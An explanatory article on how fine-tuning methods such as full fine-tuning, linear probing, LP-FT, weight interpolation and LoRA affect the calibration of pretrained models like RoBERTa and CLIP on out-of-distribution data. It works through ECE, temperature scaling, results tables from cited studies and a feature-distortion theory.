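# How the choice of fine-tuning method affects the calibration of pretrained models on unfamiliar data

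## What do calibration, distribution shift and fine-tuning mean?

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a very large, general dataset and trains it further on a fairly small dataset for one task. It is the usual way to adapt a general image or text model to a task such as classifying satellite photographs or answering exam questions. The resulting classifier assigns a probability to each answer, and it is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, if a diagnostic program gives 90% probability to each of a set of diagnoses, about nine in ten should be correct. Large pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning and less so afterwards, especially on data unlike the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the pretrained network they change, so the choice of method may determine how much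 of the original calibration is kept.

### From an input to a confidence

Pretraining, the first round of training, mostly uses data without labels made for any one task. RoBERTa, a language model common in calibration research, learns to restore words that have been hidden in a passage (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023, *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*). Models of the Llama family learn to predict the next word instead. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text. It trains on pairs of images and captions from the web, which raises the similarity between an image and its own caption relative to the captions of other images (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021, *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*).

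All these networks have the same broad shape when they classify. Every layer but the last serves to turn the input into a vector of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, and those numbers are the input's features. The last layer is the classifier head, a matrix with one column of weights per class. Multiplying the features by a column and adding up gives that class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

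$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88. Doubling both logits to 4 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98 but doesn't change the answer. Changing the overall size of the logits, or logit scale, can therefore change confidence without affecting accuracy.

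The head can come from several places. RoBERTa has no head for a new task, so researchers attach one with untrained weights. With CLIP, they can build a head out of text. They write a caption such as "a photo of a lemon" for every class, run the captions through the text network, and use the resulting vectors as the head's columns. CLIP can then classify without any training on the task, and a pretrained model used this way is called a zero-shot model. Language models such as Llama need no new head for multiple-choice questions. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) put the question in a prompt, took the model's logits for the next token (a word or a piece of one), and kept only those for A, B, C and D, or for True and False. The probability of the most likely answer then serves as the confidence.

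### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

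A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless, for example if it guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when its confidence is lower.

No finite test set holds enough predictions at each exact level of confidence to check the condition directly, so researchers group predictions of similar confidence. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these groups:

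$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose confidence falls in the $m$-th of $M$ equal intervals between 0 and 1, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. On 100 of them its confidence is 90% and it gets 70 right; on the other 100 its confidence is 60% and it gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, which papers often write as 10%.

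That would be a poor result, but not an unusual one. Guo and colleagues found ECE mostly between 4% and 10% across various image and text classifiers, and 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so on its own it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Its value also depends somewhat on the choice of groups (Guo and colleagues used 15 intervals, He and colleagues 10).

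Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, needs no groups. For each example it takes the probability the model gave to the correct answer, whether or not the model picked that answer, and computes minus the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 on the correct answer costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Papers usually report the mean over the test set. It responds to accuracy as well as to calibration, which the overconfident group above can show if each question has two options. At 90% confidence and 70 right, the mean NLL is 0.76. Lowering the confidence to an honest 70% brings it to 0.61. If the model instead kept its 90% and got 90 right, NLL would be 0.33, although a model that is right 70% of the time at 70% confidence is every bit as well calibrated. (The Brier score, a squared-error measure of the same probabilities, mixes the two qualities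 in a similar way.)

NLL on the training examples is also the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that standard fine-tuning of a classifier minimises.

Temperature scaling, the simplest fix for poorly calibrated confidence, divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The ranking of the classes does not change, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. $T$ is chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data, with the network's weights fixed. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

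A single temperature cannot correct every group separately. In the two-option example, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 90% into the right 70%, but it also lowers the group whose 60% confidence was already right to 54%, leaving an ECE of 0.03. A more serious limit is that Guo and colleagues assume the held-out data and the test data come from the same source. *Beyond Overconfidence*, a 2025 study of newer image models, drops that assumption. It reports that temperature scaling and similar corrections helped on familiar or mildly corrupted images but lost their effect as the images grew less familiar. On some test sets, they left ECE higher than no correction at all.

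### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different one. The difference between the sources is called a distribution shift. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes the type of shift that most studies of image models consider, in which the kinds of input differ but the classes stay the same and a given input would have the same label in either source.

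The standard example of distribution shift uses ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers fine-tune CLIP on ImageNet and then test it on ImageNet Sketch, which has sketches of objects from the same categories instead of natural images. They usually also test it on ImageNet-V2, a new collection made to resemble the original test set; ImageNet-R, which has renditions such as paintings and sculptures; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A contains natural images chosen because an older network had misclassified them, so it tests difficulty as much as unfamiliarity.

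With text, a shift can be a move from one question-answering set to another. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tests it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on another science set called SciQ, and on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The definition fits less neatly here, because the classes are only the option letters, and "B" means something different in every question. The sets share a multiple-choice format. In a closer match to the image case, He and colleagues fine-tune a model to judge whether two texts say the same thing, using pairs of questions from Quora, and test it on pairs from Twitter.

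Data are called "out-of-distribution" if they differ from the fine-tuning data, whether or not the model saw similar data in pretraining. The web images used to train CLIP, for example, probably include many sketches. The theory in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the pretraining data cover both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the term because a zero-shot model has not been trained on ImageNet, so even ImageNet is not in-distribution for it.

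Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues report that a large zero-shot CLIP model classifies 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 60.2% of ImageNet Sketch images. Calibration need not get worse as well. If the model's average confidence also fell by 16 points, and fell on the images it was more likely to misclassify, users could still tell how far to trust its predictions. In practice, confidence often doesn't fall this way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse under shift.

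### The fine-tuning methods

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the network. The weights below the head start at their pretrained values, while a new head starts at random values or at zero. With CLIP, the head can instead start from the text embeddings of the captions, so training begins with the zero-shot model.

Linear probing trains only the head and freezes the layers below it, so each input keeps the features that pretraining gave it. The head may start at random too, but the starting point matters little because fitting a linear head to fixed features with the usual loss is a convex problem, in which training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

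LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first trains the head on frozen features, then trains all the weights, starting from the probed head and the pretrained values of the other weights. Kumar and colleagues note that LP-FT takes about as much computation as full fine-tuning, because probing takes little.

Weight interpolation begins after fine-tuning has ended and involves no further training. It averages the two sets of weights, number by number:

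$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_1$ those of the fine-tuned model, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues, who named the method WiSE-FT, recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the task. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either parent. A pretrained model without a zero-shot head has no complete $\theta_0$ to offer; for such models *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages a linearly probed model with an LP-FT model.

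Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, so their product has the same shape as $W_0$ but a low rank, often around 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so the correction is initially zero and training starts from exactly the pretrained model. If the task needs a new classifier head, the head is trained in full alongside the adapters. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, call the approach standard practice for large language models.

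A Laplace approximation can be added to low-rank adapters after the usual training, without changing their weights. Yang and colleagues centre a Gaussian distribution on the trained adapter weights, with a spread that reflects how uncertain those weights are given the training data, and average the model's predictions over this distribution. Unlike temperature scaling, the method needs no held-out data, because the Gaussian's width can be set using the training set alone.

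### The question

Calibration is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because a method that keeps a model accurate on unfamiliar data may not keep it well calibrated. Lin and colleagues describe pretrained language models as reasonably well calibrated and say that fine-tuning for a particular domain tends to make them systematically overconfident. Even so, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models are better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) compared linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on accuracy, calibration and other safety measures, and found that damage to pretrained features, the usual explanation, did not fully account for the differences between them.

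## How much calibration does full fine-tuning lose?

Showing that fine-tuning harms a model's calibration requires measuring calibration on the same task before and after. This is possible with CLIP because it can classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot. RoBERTa needs a newly attached head, which gives meaningless probabilities until it has had some training, so researchers have instead measured its original calibration on predicting masked words, its pretraining task.

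### RoBERTa's calibration on hidden words

He and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in passages of text, the same share as in pretraining, and had RoBERTa-base, which has 110 million weights, fill them in. For each hidden token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands, and the highest probability is its confidence. They computed ECE over the guesses, then repeated the test with 30% and 50% of the tokens hidden.

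The passages came from seven sources. WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, was part of RoBERTa's pretraining data. The other six are classification datasets in three pairs. He and colleagues later fine-tuned on one dataset from each pair and kept the other as unfamiliar data. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and MNLI covers several kinds of writing. The task in the Quora and Twitter datasets is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. SWAG involves choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and HellaSWAG is a harder dataset of the same kind, whose examples exploit statistical biases in pretrained models.

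The table gives ECE in percent. Its last column comes from separate classifiers, one for each pair, after full fine-tuning (averages over five runs).

| Text source | Hidden words, 15% | Hidden words, 50% | Classification after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 3.9 | 4.3 | – |
| SNLI (fine-tuning set) | 3.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Quora (fine-tuning set) | 4.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
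| Twitter (unfamiliar) | 7.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| SWAG (fine-tuning set) | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

Raising the share of masked tokens from 15% to 50% increased ECE by 0.4 to 3.0 points. He and colleagues call the increase relatively small, and it is small in absolute terms, though ECE doubled on MNLI. RoBERTa was pretrained with only 15% masking, so its calibration held up under one sort of unfamiliar input. Still, "well calibrated" is a relative term, since ECE at 15% masking ranged from 2.7% to 7.5%, which overlaps with the 4% to 10% that Guo and colleagues found in the classifiers they set out to recalibrate.

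He and colleagues infer from these figures that pretrained features represent uncertainty well across domains, and that full fine-tuning destroys this through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. The measurements are not enough to establish this. RoBERTa was pretrained to guess hidden words, on an enormous amount of text and with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and the seven sources vary the text but not that task. Judging whether two questions mean the same thing is a new task with a new head, and features that support good probabilities for one task need not support them for the other.

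The last column of the table shows that the two kinds of calibration are only loosely connected. On the three fine-tuning sets, the classifier has a lower ECE than the word-guesser had on the same text, so fine-tuning did no visible harm there. On the three unfamiliar sets its ECE is higher, especially on HellaSWAG. Forgetting would explain this pattern, as He and colleagues could argue, but so would RoBERTa never having been calibrated on sentence completion in the first place. A better test is to compare fine-tuning methods that keep more or less of the pretrained features. In He and colleagues' own comparison, the methods that keep more were generally better calibrated on unfamiliar text.

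Some language models can answer questions without a new head, and the evidence on their calibration is mixed. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jiang, Araki and colleagues in which the text-generating models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated at question answering. Llama-type models, which are newer and far larger, can also be tested directly before and after fine-tuning. However, the natural test compares the base model with a version fine-tuned using a low-rank adapter, the usual method at that size. RoBERTa's figures for full fine-tuning may not carry over to these larger models.

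### Confidence over the course of training

He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on Quora pairs with the default settings of a widely used software library. During training, they tracked its average confidence on held-out Quora pairs, Twitter pairs and WikiText passages, which are unrelated to the task. Confidence rose on all three. It was highest on WikiText throughout, reaching nearly 100% after three passes over the training data. They report that neither temperature scaling nor stopping training early fixes this.

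The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it appears, because a Wikipedia passage has no correct label in this task and calibration is undefined without one. He and colleagues reasonably hold that a model should be unsure about inputs so far from its training data. But the classifier can only answer that an input is or isn't a pair of matching questions, and if it answered that the passage isn't, near-certainty would be hard to fault.

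Calibration did worsen on Twitter. Accuracy fell modestly, from 91.3% on Quora to 86.2% on Twitter, while ECE rose from 2.4% to 10.1%. Some of the gap may come from the labels. In the Twitter set, two tweets count as paraphrases if they share a link, whereas in the Quora set, two questions must mean the same thing. A model that had learned Quora's standard perfectly would still give confident answers that are marked wrong on Twitter wherever the two rules disagree.

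### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

The CLIP experiments of Oh and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties. Their main model is CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of 16-pixel squares. For the zero-shot model, they built the head by averaging the text vectors of 80 captions per ImageNet class. They started full fine-tuning from the same kind of head and trained for ten passes over ImageNet with the cross-entropy loss. They then tested both models on the same images and classes, using ImageNet and its five shifted counterparts. The models also have the same architecture, so the difference between their results comes from the fine-tuning. All figures below are percentages.

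| Test set | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, fine-tuned | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.5 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.7 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 70.1 | 5.4 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 44.0 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.3 | 49.1 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2 | 52.6 | 7.8 | 27.5 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 58.4 | 57.5 | 7.4 | 21.9 |

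Under distribution shift, fine-tuning roughly tripled the zero-shot model's ECE but barely changed its average accuracy. Accuracy rose by almost ten points on ImageNet-V2, the set most like ImageNet, and fell by more than seven on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and sculptures. ECE rose on both, considerably so on ImageNet-V2 despite the accuracy gain.

ImageNet Sketch is the most informative row because fine-tuning barely changes accuracy there. The zero-shot model gets 48% of the sketches right with an ECE of 8.5%. Its average confidence must be within 8.5 points of its accuracy, since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the two. The fine-tuned model gets 49% right with an ECE of 25.4%. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 75%.

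ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but for one model the error on ImageNet-A must be mostly overconfidence. Oh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and after fine-tuning it had an ECE of 46.9% and an accuracy of 18.1% on ImageNet-A. Underconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the accuracy, because confidence can't fall below zero, so at least 28.8 of the 46.9 points must be overconfidence.

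Over the five shifted sets, the ResNet-50 model's average ECE rose from 9.6% to 28.0%, again with almost no change in accuracy (42.5% before and 42.0% after). For ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, the zero-shot ECE under shift was 7.1%, but the figure after fine-tuning is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. The summary table in the main text gives 20.4% for full fine-tuning and 25.2% for LP-FT, while the detailed table in the appendix swaps the two numbers. The version that Oh and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2024 contains the same contradiction. In either case ECE about tripled, as it did for the two smaller models, but ViT-L/14 also lost several points of accuracy under shift, falling from 70.9% zero-shot to either 66.0% or 64.1%.

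The ImageNet experiments also have no error bars because of their cost, according to the checklist in the published version. The jump from 7% to 22% recurs in three architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but differences of a point or two in the same tables are less reliable.

Temperature scaling reverses part of the damage. With a temperature fitted on ImageNet, the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 has an ECE of 4.6% on ImageNet and 12.6% on average under shift, down from 8.8% and 21.9%. Only part of the loss under shift therefore came from logits that were too large overall, which a single number can correct. The 12.6% is still well above the zero-shot model's 7.4% without correction. The same table lists 12.2% for the zero-shot model after temperature scaling, which would mean that scaling worsened its calibration and left the two models about level. But that row is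 identical to the row for another fine-tuning method, so one of the two is almost certainly a copying error.

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), a wider survey, also reports that fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on all its test sets, and that only a few fine-tuned models were better calibrated than their zero-shot counterparts. It found that zero-shot CLIP models are not always better calibrated than other image classifiers. Their calibration depended heavily on the amount and source of their training data, and the models trained on LAION-80M, a collection of web images, were clearly worse calibrated than standard classifiers. The size of the loss from fine-tuning therefore depends on the pretrained model, and the low zero-shot ECE in the experiments of Oh and colleagues is partly due to the models they chose.

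Calibration can also suffer without training every weight. Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters*, found that several lighter ways of adapting CLIP also made it substantially worse calibrated than the zero-shot model under distribution shift. These included prompt learning, which trains vectors that replace the wording of the captions and leaves the networks unchanged. These results are some evidence against the view that calibration suffers in proportion to how much of the pretrained network changes.

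### Fine-tuned models against models without pretraining

An older comparison seems at first to contradict these findings. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compared fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with two models without such pretraining, Decomposable Attention and ESIM, on the same three tasks that He and colleagues later used. The fine-tuned transformers were often better calibrated on unfamiliar data. The table gives ECE in percent, averaged over five training runs.

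| Model | MNLI | Twitter | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 8.8 | 9.8 | 40.4 |
| ESIM | 12.8 | 8.4 | 19.6 |
| BERT | 7.0 | 8.5 | 12.6 |
| RoBERTa | 3.6 | 9.6 | 11.9 |

The two findings are compatible because the baselines differ. Desai and Durrett compared the calibration of fine-tuned models with that of models trained without pretraining, while Oh and colleagues compared it with that of the same models before fine-tuning. A model can lose part of the calibration it gained from pretraining during fine-tuning and still be better calibrated than one trained from scratch.

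It is harder to say how much of the advantage in 2020 came from pretraining, because the models also differ in size, architecture and accuracy. Decomposable Attention has 382,000 weights, ESIM about 4 million, and BERT and RoBERTa 110 million each. On MNLI, RoBERTa got 78.8% right and ESIM 60.9%. The two smaller models also benefit from some pretraining, since both use GloVe vectors, a set of ready-made word representations. On the Twitter pairs, all four models had an ECE between 8% and 10%, so BERT and RoBERTa had no advantage there. This similarity is consistent with the suspicion that the problem lies partly in how the Twitter set assigns its labels, but it doesn't prove it.

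Desai and Durrett also measured how far off the fine-tuned models' confidence was by finding the best temperature for each test set. For RoBERTa, it was between 1.10 and 1.39 on the familiar sets. On the unfamiliar sets, it was 1.25 for MNLI, 2.79 for Twitter and 2.77 for HellaSWAG. All are above 1, so RoBERTa was overconfident on every set, mildly on the familiar sets and MNLI and severely on Twitter and HellaSWAG. Finding the best temperature for an unfamiliar set requires labelled data from that source. The temperature fitted on SWAG lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG only from 11.9% to 11.2%.

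Changing the training target had a much larger effect. Label smoothing trains the model to give the correct answer a probability of 90% instead of the usual 100%, with the remaining 10% spread over the wrong answers. This reduced RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.9% to 2.1%, but raised its ECE on SWAG, where its confidence had been about right, from 1.8% to 8.8%.

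## Why might changing pretrained features spoil confidence?

Full fine-tuning changes every layer below the classifier head, so it can give an input different features from those it had after pretraining. Kumar et al. analyzed how this change, which they call feature distortion, affects a model's errors on unfamiliar data. He et al. attribute lost calibration to much the same damage. Kumar et al.'s theory is about errors, however, and explaining overconfidence takes further steps.

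### The two-layer linear model

Kumar and colleagues study about the simplest network that still has features and a head. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A matrix $B$ turns it into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and the head $v$ combines the features into one output:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

This model predicts a number, without classes or a softmax, and training minimises its squared error. The theory assumes that some feature matrix $B_\star$ and head $v_\star$ together give the true value for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that the pretrained matrix $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$. The features are therefore good from the start, and only the head, which begins at random values or at zero, still has to be learned.

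The training inputs don't vary in every possible direction. With 10,000 input numbers, for instance, they might span 5,000 dimensions, while unfamiliar inputs also vary in the others. Full fine-tuning moves $v$ and $B$ together, and the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

where $X$ holds one training input per row and $Y$ holds the true values. The last factor is $X$, so every update to $B$ is a combination of training inputs. If an input $u$ is perpendicular to all of them, then $Xu = 0$, the update has no effect on $Bu$, and the features of $u$ keep their pretrained values however long training lasts. Inputs within the span of the training data do get new features.

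The errors arise because fine-tuning changes features unevenly across inputs. The head learns to fit the changed features of the training inputs, but the model then applies the same head to unfamiliar inputs whose features did not change. If fine-tuning doubled every feature and halved the head's weights, the output would stay the same on all inputs.

The head could still be right for the unchanged features if it ended up at $v_\star$. But under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the quantity $vv^\top - BB^\top$ keeps its initial value throughout training. The head can't move far unless the features move too. If the head travels all the way to $v_\star$, the features of the training inputs have changed so much that the training inputs come out wrong. If it stops short, the unfamiliar inputs come out wrong. The theorem turns this dilemma into a lower bound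 on the out-of-distribution error $L_{\text{ood}}$, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

The most important term, $\varphi$, measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ is aligned with the ideal head $v_\star$, with $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. The error in the pretrained features is $\epsilon$. The cosine is larger when the pretrained features depend more on directions missing from the training data. $\Sigma$ describes how the unfamiliar inputs spread out, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the full ideal model. With good features and a badly aligned head, the right-hand side is positive, so error is unavoidable. With poor features it can be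 negative, in which case the theorem gives no useful bound.

Linear probing avoids the dilemma because it does not change $B_0$. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of its out-of-distribution error to that of fine-tuning goes to zero. Fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error, because no head fits the training data exactly on imperfect features, and fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

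### A constructed example

A minimal example, with invented numbers, has two input variables and one feature. The output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, the pretrained weights are $b = (1, 1)$, and the true value is $x_1 + x_2$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, whose true value is 1, so the loss is $(vb_1 - 1)^2$. Because $b_2$ doesn't appear in the loss, it stays at 1, so the output on the unfamiliar input $(0, 1)$ is $v$. The correct output there is 1.

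Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2b_1(vb_1 - 1), \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -2v(vb_1 - 1)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ makes the right-hand sides equal, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$, and these two conditions together determine the end point.

| Starting head $v$ | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Output on $(1,0)$ | Output on $(0,1)$ |
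|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 1 (the probed head) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |

All three models fit the training input perfectly. In the first, the head grows, but $b_1$ also grows and helps fit the training input, so the head stops growing too early for the unfamiliar input. In the third, the head starts too large and barely moves because $b_1$ shrinks to compensate. Linear probing takes $v$ to 1 from any start, and fine-tuning from there changes nothing because the error is already zero. Distortion can therefore make an output on unfamiliar data too small or too large, depending on where the head began.

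### Accuracy on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory's prediction on real image classifiers. They used CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50 networks with various kinds of pretraining for the other datasets, and chose learning rates by in-distribution validation accuracy. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution over six datasets, compared with 82.9% for linear probing, but it was 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution.

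| Fine-tuning data | Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | DomainNet photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| Living-17 (animals) | Other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 |
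| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Entity-30 (objects) | Other kinds of the same objects | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Mean | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning did better than probing only on the last two shifts, where the test set deliberately imitates the original data, as the theory predicts. The average gap comes mostly from the top three rows, which account for about 60 of the 69 points separating the two columns in total. The largest gap, on DomainNet, is a poor example of a trade-off because fine-tuning also did worse than probing in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small.

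Several further checks came out as the theory predicts. The theorem covers every moment of training, so stopping early shouldn't close the gap between fine-tuning and probing. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using the out-of-distribution test data, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy and probing 67.1%. The theorem also requires good pretrained features. With an older, weaker pretrained network on Living-17, fine-tuning beat probing out-of-distribution by 71% to 66%. LP-FT had the best average accuracy both in-distribution (85.7%) and out-of-distribution (68.9%).

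The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the error bars of 0.0001. But in the linear model, the features of sufficiently unfamiliar inputs, meaning those perpendicular to the training data, do not move at all. Here the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Photographs of brown bears are nowhere near perpendicular to photographs of black bears. LP-FT moved both sets of features about 17 to 19 times less than full fine-tuning did, which fits the theory better.

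### From error to overconfidence

The theorem gives a lower bound on squared error, not calibration error. More errors need not mean worse calibration, because confidence can fall along with accuracy. Showing that the distortion causes overconfidence would require outputs that become class probabilities, as logits do after a softmax. It would also require a reason why the distorted logits are too far apart rather than too close together, and why they stay far apart on inputs the model gets wrong. All of this would have to hold for a deep, nonlinear network trained with cross-entropy.

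The constructed example does not meet the second of these requirements. Suppose its output is the logit for one of two classes, the other class has a logit of 0, and the correctly calibrated output on the unfamiliar input is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The head that started at 3 gives 95%, which is overconfident, but the head that started at 0.2 gives 69%, which is slightly underconfident. A head that starts at zero, as new heads sometimes do, also ends at 0.79, so the example predicts slight underconfidence for one of the usual starting points.

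With cross-entropy, if the training input always has the same label, the loss keeps falling as that input's logit grows, so training has no natural end point. Fine-tuning from $b = (1,1)$ and $v = 1$ again conserves $v^2 - b_1^2$, so $v$ and $b_1$ stay equal. When the logit on the training input reaches 9, both are 3, and the logit on the unfamiliar input is 3, a probability of 95%. Linear probing to the same training logit needs $v = 9$, which also gives the unfamiliar input a logit of 9 and a probability above 99.9%. If the initial 73% is right for the unfamiliar input, both models are badly overconfident, and the probed one is worse. The loss causes the overconfidence here, and the change in features reduces it. Real networks have other ways to enlarge a logit, such as lengthening the head's weight vectors, so the example shows only that distorting features doesn't cause overconfidence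 by itself.

Two experiments on the same kind of CLIP model also suggest that accuracy and calibration have partly different causes. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from a randomly initialised head, while Oh and colleagues started from a head built from caption texts, which is much closer to a good one. The two fine-tuned models were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but on larger shifts the model with the text head was far ahead, by about 18 points on ImageNet-R and 16 on ImageNet-A. Batch sizes and other training settings also differed, but the theory predicts this pattern for a better starting head. Yet the average ECE under shift of the model with the text head roughly tripled. The better start seems to have protected most of its accuracy but little of its calibration. Kumar and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the model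 with the random head was even worse calibrated.

### Merging of familiar and unfamiliar inputs

He et al. link features to confidence more directly. Once training ends, the head is fixed, so confidence depends only on the features. Two inputs with nearly the same features therefore get nearly the same confidence, even if only one resembles the training data.

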